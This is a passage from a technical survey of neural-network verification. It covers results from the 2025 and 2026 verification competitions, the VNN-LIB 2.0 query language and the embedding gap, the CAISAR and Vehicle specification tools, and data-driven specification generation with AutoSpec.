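SuperSimple is a deliberately basic entry by Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers. It runs one attack, then computes two kinds of linear bound, and never branches. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but proved only 544 properties, 27% as many. This suggests that simple methods can find most counterexamples and that more sophisticated ones are needed mainly for proofs.

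### Easy and hard benchmarks

The share of instances solved varies widely from one benchmark to the next:

| Benchmark (parameters per network) | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (13,000) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.4% |
| Malware classifiers (102,000 to 1.5 million) | 100% | 98.7% | 97.3% | 99.3% |
| VGGNet16 image classifier (138 million) | 100% | 88.9% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
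| TinyImageNet classifier (3.6 million) | 88.5% | 89.0% | 55.0% | 68.0% |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers (2.5 to 3.8 million) | 80.0% | 79.0% | 59.5% | 68.5% |
| Traffic-sign classifiers (0.9 to 1.7 million) | 80.0% | 48.9% | 2.2% | 0% |
| "Challenging Certified Training" image classifiers | 63.3% | 55.0% | 26.7% | 33.3% |
| Small vision transformers (68,000 to 76,000) | 61.5% | 55.5% | 35.0% | 31.5% |

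A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every instance for VGGNet16, the largest network in the table, but fewer than two thirds for the transformers, which have about 1/2,000 as many parameters. Some of the VGGNet16 specifications let only a single pixel vary. Transformers contain several operations that are harder to bound than ReLU, and the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the transformer benchmark, removed every instance that simple linear bounds could prove.

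With that kind of selection, the low percentages make verifiers look worse than users would find them. To build the benchmark "Challenging Certified Training", Kaulen first ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness properties of six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. Only 2,994, or 5%, were unsolved after 1,000 seconds. Kaulen drew 18 of the benchmark's 60 instances from those 2,994.

However, the α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24 regular benchmarks. Any participant can propose one and the others vote, but the winning team knew those seven unusually well. On one of them, which concerns the stability of a drone controller, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 instances and no other tool solved more than nine.

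### When a correct answer is not a proof

For most instances, the organisers don't know the true answer. If tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply a valid counterexample. A tool that wrongly answers "holds" therefore earns full points unless another tool refutes it.

ACT's result on the transformer benchmark is hard to believe. The verifier, from the University of New South Wales, got credit for proving all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. On CIFAR-100, ACT solved only 24.5%. The transformer benchmark contains few violated instances by design, and its creators warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT may use a better method for transformers, but it may also have returned "holds" without a proof.

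SobolBox samples a network's outputs, searches for the extremes and returns "holds" if none of them breaks the property. Its developer acknowledges that these answers are unsound. SobolBox still received points for 115 "holds" answers on ACAS Xu because all of them happened to be correct.

In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found that, because of rounding, the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. They scored that year's regular track twice, once with exact checks and once with a tolerance of one millionth. The tolerance raised SobolBox's count of incorrect answers from 55 to 437 and made NNV and nnenum swap places in the ranking.

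Under the organisers' compromise for 2026, a counterexample whose output misses the violation by no more than 0.0001 earns full points but cannot refute another tool's "holds" verdict. On a new cruise-control benchmark with 50 instances, α,β-CROWN got credit for 34 proofs and Vibecheck for 17 counterexamples, with no penalties for either. Those add up to 51, so opposite answers both counted as correct on at least one instance.

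The 2025 edition was smaller, with 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks and seven tools in the final ranking. Under the same scoring, α,β-CROWN won with 1,566.9 points out of 1,600, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4. Kaulen and colleagues concluded that the best tools were converging on linear bounds and branch and bound on a GPU, and Vibecheck's result fits that pattern. The organisers wanted much the same improvements in both years: less tuning, stricter tests of soundness and, eventually, proofs that a separate program can check.

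### How much runs unaided

Verifiers run without help once somebody has set them up, and the competition requires their install scripts to obtain any licences they need. Networks are supplied in ONNX format and queries in VNN-LIB, so many tools can use the same pair of files. In 2026 the organisers published their evaluation platform, so anyone can repeat the process on their own server.

Before that point, the teams choose their tools' settings, often separately for each benchmark. NNV's developers, for example, choose the starting approximation based on the size of the network and its input. In 2025 the teams had to fix their settings before the organisers released the final test sets, but they already knew the benchmarks. A company with a new network has no such settings to copy, so its results may be worse than those in the competition.

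NeuralSAT, which its developers say needs no tuning, gives some idea of how much performance a verifier loses without it. It came second in the 2025 competition. The developers list the same version of the code for 2026, when it fell to fourth but still solved 78% of the regular instances.

Licences are another obstacle. According to their developers, all top seven tools in 2026 use commercial or closed-source software for at least some problems. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright use Gurobi, a commercial optimiser. NNV and CORA run in MATLAB. PyRAT is closed source but free for academic research. The highest-placed tool that needs no such software is n2v, a version of NNV that its developers rewrote in Python partly to make it easier to adopt.

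Unsupported operations cause the most manual work. Bright handles only ReLU networks with fully connected and convolutional layers, and Agate could not handle operations whose output size depends on the input. Only three tools solved a single traffic-sign instance.

Benchmark designers often change the network to suit the verifiers, as they did with the database index. For the transformer benchmark, they cut the network to two or three layers and replaced one standard type of layer with another. For an object detector, they swapped the main part of the network for a much smaller one, so the solved share of 92% applies only to the simplified network. A team working on power grids needed trigonometric functions in its specification, but the older query language lacked them, so the team built the formulas into the network.

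### What NNV3 adds

NNV3, which Tumlin and colleagues presented in September 2026, extends verification to more kinds of data and questions. It combines several of the team's earlier prototypes, using the star set as the common description. For video, the anchor c is a whole clip and each direction v is one way the clip may vary. For networks that work on graphs, such as power-grid models, the star set also includes the connections between nodes. A fairness mode checks whether a decision stays the same when a sensitive attribute changes, over a continuous region of inputs instead of a list of test cases.

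ModelStar may be the most useful addition for a developer. It lets the weights vary as well as the inputs, so one proof can remain valid for every network whose weights lie within a small distance of the original, including versions with rounded weights.

Tumlin and colleagues tested ModelStar on 100 images of handwritten digits. When every weight in one layer could shift by 0.2% of that layer's weight range, roughly the error from rounding to 8 bits, ModelStar proved the classification of 69 images safe. An earlier method, Certificated-Robust, did so for 13. The result covers changes to one layer at a time, and the computation required rises steeply with wider layers or when several layers change at once. ModelStar also doesn't yet model the integer arithmetic that a compressed network would use.

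When exact analysis would take too long, NNV3 offers a probabilistic mode. It runs the network on samples and uses a statistical method called conformal inference to estimate a region that contains the output with a stated probability. The method works for any network design, and Tumlin and colleagues apply it to large networks that outline organs in lung X-rays. The result is a statistical guarantee, like those from simulation testing, so users have to distinguish it from the tool's proofs. Tumlin and colleagues describe their experiments as demonstrations of feasibility, so the experiments provide little evidence of how far the new features scale.

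### Running several verifiers at once

A user can run several verifiers side by side, as a portfolio, and take the first answer instead of tuning one verifier. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, examines how programs can configure verifiers and predict their running times. One chapter, *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV*, compares verifiers on local robustness by the instances they solve, their running time and how much each adds to a group of others. It finds that the top verifiers complement each other strongly and that none is consistently the best. In the 2022 competition, for instance, nnenum and another verifier, PeregriNN, both did well on fully connected networks, but each solved many instances that the other did not. These results favour using a portfolio. Auto-Verify, an open-source package, supports this by giving several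 verifiers a common installer and interface.

The 2026 results weaken the case for combining verifiers if the aim is to solve more instances. α,β-CROWN solved at least as many instances as any other tool on 22 of the 24 regular benchmarks. It left 209 instances unsolved, so adding other tools could have raised its total by less than 7%, even if they had solved all 209. Of those, 77 are the transformer instances that ACT may or may not have proved.

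A portfolio could still save time. On the first ACAS Xu instance, nnenum took 1.0 seconds, PyRAT 2.1 and NNV 98.3. On another instance with a different ACAS Xu network, PyRAT again took 2.1 seconds, but nnenum took 38.9. ACT took 1.4 seconds on the first instance and 99.3 on the other. These differences are hard to predict from the networks, which all have the same design.

A program can confirm a verifier's counterexample but not its answer that a property holds, so a portfolio of verifiers that accepts the first "holds" is only as trustworthy as its least reliable member. Requiring two verifiers to agree lowers that risk, but the portfolio can then no longer prove properties that only one verifier can prove.

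## How does a requirement become a query that a verifier can read?

The braking requirement is in metres and metres per second, but a query is about the numbers that enter and leave the network. Those numbers usually have a different scale, because networks learn best from inputs of similar size, so a person or a program has to convert the requirement's values to the network's scale.

### The braking query by hand

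Suppose the car's software divides the gap by 100 and the closing speed by 40 before passing them to the network. If the sensors measure gaps up to 100 m and closing speeds up to 40 m/s, the scaled inputs x₀ and x₁ both lie between 0 and 1. The brake command y₀ needs no scaling.

| Requirement | Line in the query |
|---|---|
| The gap is at most 20 m | 0 ≤ x₀ ≤ 0.2 |
| The closing speed is at least 10 m/s | 0.25 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 |
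| The brake command is at least 0.5 | y₀ < 0.5 |

As in other queries, the last line asks for a violation.

Suppose the engineer converts the gap but forgets to convert the speed, and writes x₁ ≥ 10. Since x₁ is also at most 1, no input satisfies the query. The verifier returns UNSAT, which means the specification holds, and it would do so for any network, including one that never brakes. The verifier has worked correctly, but the specification is vacuous, meaning that it holds only because no input meets its precondition.

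Forgetting to convert the gap is less dangerous. The condition x₀ ≤ 20 is then true of every input, so the query requires half braking even when the car ahead is 100 m away. A network that brakes correctly fails this query, and the engineer could recognize the mistake from a counterexample at 90 m.

A wrong constant is harder to spot. If the software divides gaps by 100 but the engineer believes it divides by 120, the engineer sets the limit to 20/120, or about 0.167, and the proof covers gaps only up to 16.7 m. The proof is valid and its claim isn't empty, but it leaves out the last 3.3 m.

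An empty precondition is at least easy to detect. The engineer can delete the line about the output and run the verifier again. The verifier should find an input at once. If it returns UNSAT instead, no input satisfies the precondition. This check would not catch the wrong constant.

### What the first common language left open

Most verifiers read queries in VNN-LIB. Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues built its first version from two existing formats. It uses ONNX for the network and SMT-LIB, an established language for logical constraints, for the property (*Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet*, 2023).

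An inconsistency in their paper shows why such a language needs exact definitions. Their example is a cruise controller whose acceleration must stay within the limits of the commercial controller it imitates. The formula sets these limits at −3 and 1, but the sentence explaining it gives −1 and 3. The formula is probably right, since cars brake harder than they accelerate, but a verifier would process either version without reporting an error.

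The other slip is in how pixels are numbered. Version 1.0 allowed people to number the elements of a grid in a single sequence. Demarchi and colleagues call the order "row-major", which means along the first row, then along the second, but their formula runs down the columns. In a grid with two rows and three columns, the second element of the first row is X_1 according to the description and X_2 according to the formula, so two developers could both follow the paper and verify different pixels.

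The language also made queries long. Cordeiro and colleagues found that local robustness, which can be written as a one-line formula, needs a query of a couple of thousand lines for one small image, because each pixel needs its own bounds. Users also had to negate the property by hand, as in the last line of the braking query.

### What version 2.0 defines

Daggitt announced VNN-LIB 2.0 in December 2025 in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*. Roy and colleagues trace its design to four faults in version 1.0, which had no formal syntax, no types, no semantics and no way to refer to more than one network.

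Because the language had no formal syntax, developers of different verifiers had implemented incompatible variants of it. Version 2.0 has a complete grammar. A query begins with the version number, then declares one or more networks, then lists assertions about their inputs and outputs. Free parsers in C++, Python and Julia check a query against these rules. Daggitt reports that they run between 2 and 1,000 times as fast as the parsers in some existing verifiers.

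The limit of one network ruled out many useful requirements. For the braking controller, an engineer might want a shorter gap never to lead to weaker braking:

for all g₁ ≤ g₂ and all v: f(g₁, v) ≥ f(g₂, v).

This requirement compares two runs of the network. In version 1.0, the engineer had to build a new ONNX file containing two copies of the network, so the verifier would check a different file from the one in the car. In version 2.0, the query declares the network twice and marks the second declaration "equal-to" the first. A verifier can then reuse bounds from one copy for the other. The mark "isomorphic-to" covers networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. Queries can also refer to values inside a network and to networks with several inputs or outputs.

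Networks normally run in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds every result, but many verifiers calculate as if the numbers were exact. Version 1.0 gave users no way to specify which they wanted. In version 2.0, each input and output has a declared type, such as float32 (32-bit floating point) or real. A user who chooses "real" allows the verifier to ignore rounding and accepts that the result may not hold for the network as it runs. The type checker also rejects comparisons between different number types and references to elements that don't exist. It can't catch the engineer's mistake with the closing speed, because 10 is a valid real number.

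The semantics defines the mathematical problem that a query represents. A query is satisfiable for a given network f if there is an input X such that every assertion is true when Y = f(X). Developers need this definition in writing before they can prove that a tool reads or produces queries correctly.

The difficult part is f, because an ONNX file defines the network and ONNX has no formal semantics. Cordeiro and colleagues note that the ONNX documentation explains convolution in a single sentence and, for several operations, refers readers to other software for details. New ONNX versions also keep appearing, and each could have required a new version of VNN-LIB.

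Roy and colleagues avoid this with what they call a network theory, a list of everything that VNN-LIB needs from a model format:

- the number types, and what each operation and comparison does with them
- what counts as a tensor (a grid of numbers) and what counts as a model
- a way to refer to the output of any node in the model
- rules for deciding whether a model fits the declared types and shapes, and whether two models have the same structure
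- a function that gives, for each node output, the mathematical function that the model computes there.

VNN-LIB is defined entirely in terms of this list, and each version of ONNX's operator set fills in the entries. If ONNX adds a number type, only the entries change. The query doesn't name the ONNX version, because the verifier takes it from the network file. If a query involves several files with different versions, the verifier should currently report an error.

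This makes the definition of VNN-LIB precise, but it doesn't supply the missing definition of ONNX. In 2024, a working group began to write one for a subset of ONNX's operations, but by May 2026 it had announced no release date. Roy and colleagues checked the internal consistency of their VNN-LIB definition by formalising all of it in Agda, another language for computer-checked proofs.

### The same query in version 2.0

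Following their grammar, the braking query would be:

```
(vnnlib-version 2.0)

(declare-network brake
  (declare-input  X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(assert (>= X[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 0.2))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.25))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))
(assert (<  Y[0] 0.5))
```

The numbers in square brackets after "real" give the shapes, so this network has two inputs and one output. X[0] is the scaled gap and X[1] the scaled closing speed. The name "brake" is a placeholder for an ONNX file, which the user specifies when starting the verifier.

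It is less clear which verifiers can read this. Roy and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that the teams behind several leading verifiers had committed to version 2.0, but did not name them. They also expected the 2026 competition to include benchmarks in that version. Daggitt had planned for a team of students to help upgrade existing verifiers in early 2026.

The VNN-LIB standard defines a common command line, including a "supports" command that lists a verifier's capabilities. VNN-LIB's solver database installs each registered verifier, runs this command and stores the output, so users can search for a verifier that handles, say, convolution layers. A verifier may conform to version 2.0 and still accept only queries about a single network, so a user who wants to compare two runs has to check for that capability. For verifiers that have not switched to version 2.0, VNN-LIB's Python package can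 convert a query into the format used in earlier competitions.

### The embedding gap

Version 2.0 gives the line x₁ ≥ 0.25 an exact meaning, but nothing in the query connects 0.25 with 10 m/s. Cordeiro and colleagues call this disconnect between real-world quantities and the network's numbers the embedding gap.

Property 1 of ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system, illustrates the gap. If the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away and much slower than the aircraft, the score for "clear of conflict" must be at most 1,500. The software calculates that score by multiplying the network's raw output by about 373.95 and adding about 7.52. The limit in a query about the raw output is therefore (1,500 − 7.52)/373.95, or about 3.991, which an aviation expert would have no reason to recognise.

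Some inputs can take only a few separate values. Suppose the braking network had a third input for a rain sensor, with 0 for dry and 1 for wet. The exact condition is "x₂ = 0 or x₂ = 1", but each "or" makes the query harder to verify, and ten such inputs would have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. People therefore usually write 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1. A proof over that range covers both dry and wet roads, but the verifier may return a counterexample with x₂ = 0.37, which the sensor never produces.

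To state what a correct translation has to achieve, Cordeiro and colleagues write e for the code that turns measurements into network inputs, f for the network and u for the code that turns its outputs back into real-world quantities. In the braking example, e(gap, speed) = (gap/100, speed/40), and u leaves the brake command unchanged. The rest of the program, s, uses the combination u∘f∘e, which applies e first, then f, then u. The proof that the whole program is safe then consists of three lemmas:

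1. Ξ(f)
2. for all g: Ξ(g) implies Φ(u∘g∘e)
3. for all h: Φ(h) implies Ψ(s(h))

Ψ is what people want from the whole program, for example that the car never hits the vehicle ahead. Φ, the solution property, is the requirement in metres and metres per second. Lemma 3 concerns the car, its brakes and its surroundings, and involves the network only through Φ. Ξ, the network property, is the requirement in scaled numbers that if 0 ≤ x₀ ≤ 0.2 and 0.25 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1, then y₀ ≥ 0.5. A verifier proves lemma 1 by showing that the query has no solution.

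Lemma 2 checks the translation, and its proof for the braking query takes a few lines. Dividing any gap from 0 to 20 m by 100 gives an x₀ between 0 and 0.2, and dividing any closing speed from 10 to 40 m/s by 40 gives an x₁ between 0.25 and 1. If g satisfies Ξ, its output for these inputs is at least 0.5, and u returns it unchanged.

But the original requirement set no upper limit on the closing speed. Two cars driving towards each other, each at 25 m/s, have a closing speed of 50 m/s, so x₁ = 1.25, which the query does not cover. Lemma 2 is therefore false for the requirement as first written. The engineer has to extend the query, cap the speed in the software or state that the requirement covers closing speeds only up to 40 m/s.

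Trying to prove lemma 2 would also expose the vacuous query. If Ξ contains both "x₁ at least 10" and "x₁ at most 1", every network satisfies it, including one that always returns 0. Lemma 2 would then falsely imply that this network brakes correctly.

The available tools make lemma 2 awkward to prove. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025) explain in *Vehicle* that verifiers can't handle the yes-or-no values and general code in e and u. In an interactive theorem prover such as Agda, a person would have to write out Ξ by hand, and Ξ can involve tens of thousands of inputs. Instead, people usually write the specification separately for each tool and judge by eye that the versions agree.

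### One robustness specification in two languages

With CAISAR and Vehicle, people write the specification once, in a more readable form, and a program produces the queries. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) extends WhyML, the language of an established platform for proving ordinary programs correct. Vehicle has its own dependently typed language, in which a type can contain values, such as the height and width of an image.

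Cordeiro and colleagues show, in both languages, a specification of local robustness for every image in a dataset of handwritten digits. Each version takes a few dozen lines.

| | CAISAR | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Size of an image | a condition in the formula | part of the type: 28 by 28 |
| Network and dataset | the specification reads the files | the specification gives only their types, and the user supplies the files when compiling |
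| Numbers | 64-bit floating point | rational numbers |
| Scaling of inputs | becomes part of the network | becomes part of the query |
| Tools that it can run | nine, including α,β-CROWN, PyRAT, nnenum and Marabou | Marabou |
| Training | no | also compiles the specification into a loss function, the error score that training reduces |

Vehicle's types include the image size, so a reference to the 29th row of a 28-row image causes an error before any verifier starts. In CAISAR, the person writing the specification has to add a condition that fixes the length of each list of numbers, and CAISAR reports an error identifying the condition if it is missing.

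Named quantities also help catch mistakes. An example specification in the paper by Daggitt and colleagues defines an index called currentPosition but then refers to currentSensor, an undefined name that a compiler can reject. If someone swaps x₀ and x₁ in a bare query, no tool will report an error, because both names are valid.

Each compiler then has to negate the property and break it into queries. For one image, a violation means that at least one of the nine other digits scores as high as the correct one. Many verifiers' query formats have no "or", so Vehicle may need up to nine queries per image. It stores a plan for combining the answers and converts any counterexample back into the original units.

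### Where the scaling goes

Daggitt and colleagues demonstrate Vehicle on a car that has to stay on a straight road in a changing cross-wind. The network receives the current and previous readings of the car's sideways position, p and q, in metres from the centre of the road. It returns a change in sideways velocity, y. The specification requires that, if p and q both lie between −3.25 and 3.25,

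−1.25 < y + 2p − q < 1.25.

The user also writes down the scaling, x = (position + 4)/8. Vehicle solves this for the positions, which gives p = 8x₀ − 4 and q = 8x₁ − 4, and substitutes:

y + 2p − q = y + 16x₀ − 8x₁ − 4.

After scaling, the limits of ±3.25 m become 0.09375 and 0.90625. Vehicle leaves the network unchanged and produces two queries, because the postcondition can fail at either end. The verifier searches for an input with 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y ≤ 2.75 in one query and 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y ≥ 5.25 in the other. These are the inequalities Daggitt and colleagues print, with the signs rearranged. A person could do this algebra, but would have to repeat it without error every time the scaling or the requirement changed.

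CAISAR changes the network instead. Its compiler adds the scaling to the front of the network as extra operations and exports a new ONNX file, so the query can contain "gap ≤ 20" directly. The same method can join several networks into one, even when the output of one is the input of another. Existing verifiers can then check properties that version 1.0 of VNN-LIB couldn't express. The drawback, which Roy and colleagues raise about merged networks, is that the verifier checks a different file from the one the car runs.

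The modified networks are also harder to verify. Alberti and colleagues compared the two forms of the ACAS Xu problem on ten properties, each checked on one network. PyRAT reached an answer on six properties with scaled inputs, but on two with raw units and the scaling inside the network. nnenum answered all ten in the first form and seven in the second, where it crashed on the other three because of a known bug in its ONNX reader. Marabou could not run the modified networks because it does not support one of the added operations.

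Marabou's Python interface supports that operation, but with raw units it reported counterexamples to four properties that nnenum proved. Even with scaled inputs, it still reported a counterexample to one of the four, while Marabou itself proved that property. Alberti and colleagues found the contradictions because CAISAR sent the same specification to several verifiers. This is a good argument for the platform, since a user who had only the Python interface might have started repairing a network that had nothing wrong with it.

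The slowdown probably comes from how CAISAR encodes the scaling, and other encodings may avoid it. Multiplying gap/100 by a weight w gives the same result as multiplying the gap by w/100, so in exact arithmetic an encoding could build the scaling into the first layer's weights. CAISAR instead splits the input into single numbers and adds separate operations for them, but verifiers work fastest on whole grids of numbers.

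CAISAR's translation of support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, also makes verification slower. On ten robustness problems, CAISAR with PyRAT gave the same answers as SAVer, a specialised tool, but took about 20 seconds per problem, compared with about 0.045 seconds for SAVer.

### What the two languages cannot do

A verifier may be unable to prove a property even when the property can be stated. Alberti and colleagues used CAISAR to require that two networks' outputs differ by at most 0.125 for every valid input, and every verifier they tried ran out of time. In another test, which fed one network's output into a second, nnenum and PyRAT reached no answer within an hour, and Marabou's Python interface reported that the property does not hold. Given that interface's record on ACAS Xu, this result needs to be checked against the networks themselves.

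Vehicle can express only what Marabou can check. One consequence is that constraints must be linear. Suppose the engineer wants to replace the fixed 20 m with the car's stopping distance, which grows with the square of its speed:

if gap ≤ v²/12, then brake ≥ 0.5.

Vehicle rejects this condition because it multiplies v by itself. A workaround is to divide the speeds into bands and use a straight line in each. For example, between 10 and 20 m/s, the line 8.33 + 2.5(v − 10) meets the curve at both ends (apart from rounding) and lies above it in between. The condition "gap ≤ 8.33 + 2.5(v − 10)" therefore covers every case in the original and some extra ones. A proof still holds for the original requirement, but the network has to satisfy a stricter one.

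Neither language can check statements that mix "for every" with "there is", such as "for every closing speed there is a gap at which the car brakes fully". Vehicle identifies the part of the specification that causes the problem, which is useful for long specifications, and some of its examples exceed 300 lines. CAISAR also avoids "if … then … else" inside the network, since few verifiers support it.

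Vehicle's main practical limit is its choice of verifiers. It can run only Marabou, according to *Verifying a specification*, a page of its manual. It can also write VNN-LIB files, but a user who wants to check these with α,β-CROWN has to run that verifier and combine the answers without Vehicle's help. Vehicle also doesn't check whether Marabou supports the network's layers.

The teams disagree about whether CAISAR closes the embedding gap. Daggitt and colleagues write that it doesn't, and Cordeiro and colleagues credit only Vehicle with addressing the gap. Alberti and colleagues present CAISAR as a way to bridge it, and their ACAS Xu specification states the limits in feet and the scaling as explicit functions. CAISAR gained these functions in June 2024, according to its change log (CAISAR, 2024), so the claim that it doesn't close the gap seems out of date, at least for scaling.

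Vehicle still goes further. It can export a verified specification to Agda, where people can combine it with a proof about the rest of the program. Daggitt and colleagues have also proved in Agda that the translation into queries is sound. Their proof establishes lemma 2 for every specification the compiler accepts, provided that the compiler, a separate Haskell program, follows the translation they proved correct.

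Neither tool checks that the specification scales gaps the same way the car's software does. A person types "divide by 100" into the specification, and the software contains its own copy of that instruction. If a developer later changes the software to divide by 120 and retrains the network, the specification will still compile. The proof will still cover inputs up to 0.2, but 0.2 will now represent a gap of 24 m instead of 20 m. This error is safe because every gap up to 20 m is still covered. If the developer had changed 100 to 80 instead, 0.2 would represent only 16 m, and the proof would not cover gaps between 16 and 20 m.

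## Can specifications be generated from data or from older algorithms?

CAISAR and Vehicle translate a specification, but somebody has to write it first. An engineer can choose limits for a braking controller, but nobody has such limits for many other networks, such as those that predict the speed of a mobile connection or choose the picture quality of a video stream. Researchers have therefore tried to generate specifications from recorded data, from the older algorithm that a network replaces, and from the neurons of the trained network itself. A proof against such a specification establishes only that the network agrees with the source used to generate it.

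### Turning a decision tree into boxes

*AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) trains a decision tree on a table of recorded inputs and their outputs. A decision tree sorts the records through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "is the gap at most 20 m?". The training algorithm selects the questions that best separate different outputs. Each path of answers ends in a leaf, and every record belongs to exactly one leaf.

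Each question in the tree compares one input with one number, so the answers along a path define a box of inputs. Suppose the data are thousands of recorded moments of good human driving, and one path is "gap at most 20 m, gap more than 12 m, closing speed more than 10 m/s". Those limits become the precondition. For the postcondition, AutoSpec uses the range within one standard deviation of the mean brake command in that path's leaf. If the mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.1, the network's brake command must be between 0.6 and 0.8. If the outputs are classes instead of numbers, the postcondition is the most common class in the leaf.

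Verifiers handle this form of specification well, since it needs only a range for each input and output. But the engineer asked for a brake command of at least 0.5, and the generated specification also forbids 0.9 because the recorded drivers seldom braked that hard. Data on what drivers usually did can't establish what else would have been acceptable.

Jin and colleagues compared the tree with two simpler ways of drawing boxes. A grid cuts the range of each input into ten equal parts. Clustering groups similar inputs and draws a box around each group. Both methods use the outputs only after the boxes are fixed. For all three methods, Jin and colleagues discarded any specification whose output range was wider than 20% of the full range, since a very wide range is too easy to satisfy.

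### How well the boxes fit new records

To judge the specifications, Jin and colleagues used the 30% of records that they had set aside for evaluation. Precision is the share of covered records whose output lies in the required range. Recall is

covered and in range / (covered and in range + not covered),

so a record that a box covers but gets wrong does not count in recall at all. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

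| Task (number of inputs) | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points on a spiral (2) | AutoSpec | 99.26% | 100% | 99.63% |
| | Grid | 94.94% | 98.83% | 96.85% |
| | Clustering | 93.88% | 87.08% | 90.36% |
| Throughput prediction (4) | AutoSpec | 71.89% | 99.97% | 83.63% |
| | Grid | 77.60% | 99.48% | 87.19% |
| | Clustering | 69.64% | 99.85% | 82.05% |
| | Human experts | 89.62% | 38.86% | 54.22% |
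| Intrusion detection (78) | AutoSpec | 99.96% | 100% | 99.98% |
| | Clustering | 88.98% | 98.97% | 93.71% |
| Radio beam management (4,096) | AutoSpec | 43.22% | 100% | 60.36% |
| | Clustering | 38.05% | 10.65% | 16.65% |

AutoSpec's recall is high because of how it builds specifications. The leaves divide up the whole input space, so every new record falls in one of them and is covered unless that leaf was discarded. The 100% recall for beam management is therefore not an achievement, and more than half of the records there violate the specification that covers them.

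Results were much better for intrusion detection, which sorts network traffic into nine kinds, including harmless traffic and various attacks. Only 288 of 798,114 records broke their specification. But attackers can change tactics, and Jin and colleagues warn that the specifications may not be valid if new data differ from the old.

For throughput prediction, the inputs are the last four speeds of a mobile connection and the output is the next speed. The simple grid had higher precision and F1 than the tree. The experts divided speeds into ten levels and wrote specifications only for histories that were steady or moved in one direction. For example, after levels 0, 2, 4 and 6, the next should be 8. The experts' specifications were right more often than any of the generated ones but covered only about two fifths of the records. For the two tasks with more inputs, the experts could not write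 any specifications, and the grid method did not finish within its six-hour limit. Dividing each of 78 inputs into ten parts gives 10⁷⁸ cells.

Jin and colleagues report that AutoSpec's F1 was on average 68% higher than the next best method's. Nearly all of that gain comes from beam management, where clustering did very badly. On the other three tasks, AutoSpec's F1 ranged from 4% lower to 7% higher than the next best method's.

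### Testing the guarantee

Each generated specification comes with a statistical guarantee. It rests on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent samples is likely to be from the true average. Jin and colleagues define a specification's accuracy as 1 minus the share of all N records that lie in its box and break its output range. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)).

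For 50,000 records and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.55 percentage points, so a measured accuracy of 97% guarantees at least 96.45%.

The definition of accuracy is flawed because it counts every record outside the box as correct. If a specification's box contains 100 of the 50,000 records and the specification is wrong about all 100, its accuracy is still 99.8%, and the formula guarantees at least 99.25%.

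A user needs to know the accuracy inside the box. Hoeffding's inequality can bound that too, but N is then the number of records in the box. With 100 such records, the 95% margin is about 12 percentage points. A one-point margin would require about 15,000 records in every box.

The inequality also assumes that the specification was fixed before anyone looked at the data. But AutoSpec uses the same records to set the box and the range and to measure the accuracy. A deep enough tree can give every record its own leaf, so that each specification fits its one record perfectly, however badly it does on new ones. The tree for beam management could be up to 70 splits deep.

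This second problem is easy to fix. Jin and colleagues already had records that played no part in building the tree, and they could have computed the guarantee from those. They would also have to allow for the number of specifications, because if each guarantee may fail with probability 5%, up to 50 in a set of 1,000 could fail on average. Replacing δ with δ/1,000 keeps the probability that any of the 1,000 fails to at most 5%. With 50,000 records, this raises the margin only from 0.55 to 1.0 percentage points.

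They did use the evaluation records to test the guarantee. For each specification, they drew 100 random subsets of the records and checked how often the specification reached its guaranteed accuracy. Every AutoSpec specification passed on all four tasks, including beam management, where precision was 43%.

This result was almost inevitable, because the test also counts records that a box doesn't cover as correct. Judging by the data split, the tree for beam management had about 90,000 records, which gives a margin of 0.4 percentage points. A box that contains well under 0.4% of the records would therefore pass even if it were wrong about all of them.

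### Checking a network against the boxes

Jin and colleagues then trained a small network, with layers of 4, 10, 5 and 1 neurons, to predict throughput. They checked it with auto_LiRPA, a library that computes linear bounds, and found counterexamples. In one, the network predicted a sharp drop after the four past speeds had risen steadily, and another showed the reverse. Both look like real faults, but Jin and colleagues don't report how many specifications the network satisfied or broke.

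Even a count would be hard to interpret, because at 71.89% precision, a network that predicted every evaluation record exactly would break the specifications on 222,587 of the 791,721 covered records. Some of these violations come from how AutoSpec sets the ranges. If the outputs in a leaf follow a bell curve, about 32% of them are more than one standard deviation from the mean.

Some sets of specifications are also impossible for a ReLU network to satisfy. Suppose that, in the braking example, the neighbouring leaf covers gaps just above 20 m and requires a brake command between 0.2 and 0.4. The network would have to output at least 0.6 at exactly 20 m but at most 0.4 at gaps just above it. A ReLU network's output is continuous, so it must violate at least one of the two specifications, even if it drives well.

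The decision tree's own predictions jump at the edges of its leaves, and they satisfy every specification in the set. Verifying a network against the full set therefore amounts to checking whether it agrees, within a tolerance, with a decision tree trained on recorded data. Disagreements may show a developer where to look for faults. But in throughput prediction, the tree often disagrees with the records, so many of its disagreements with the network would not be faults in the network.

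### Copying older algorithms

A neural network inside a computer system often replaces an algorithm that engineers have used and corrected for years. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues, 2024) generates specifications from these older algorithms. Its tool, SpecTRA, requires the network to do what at least one trusted algorithm would do in similar conditions.

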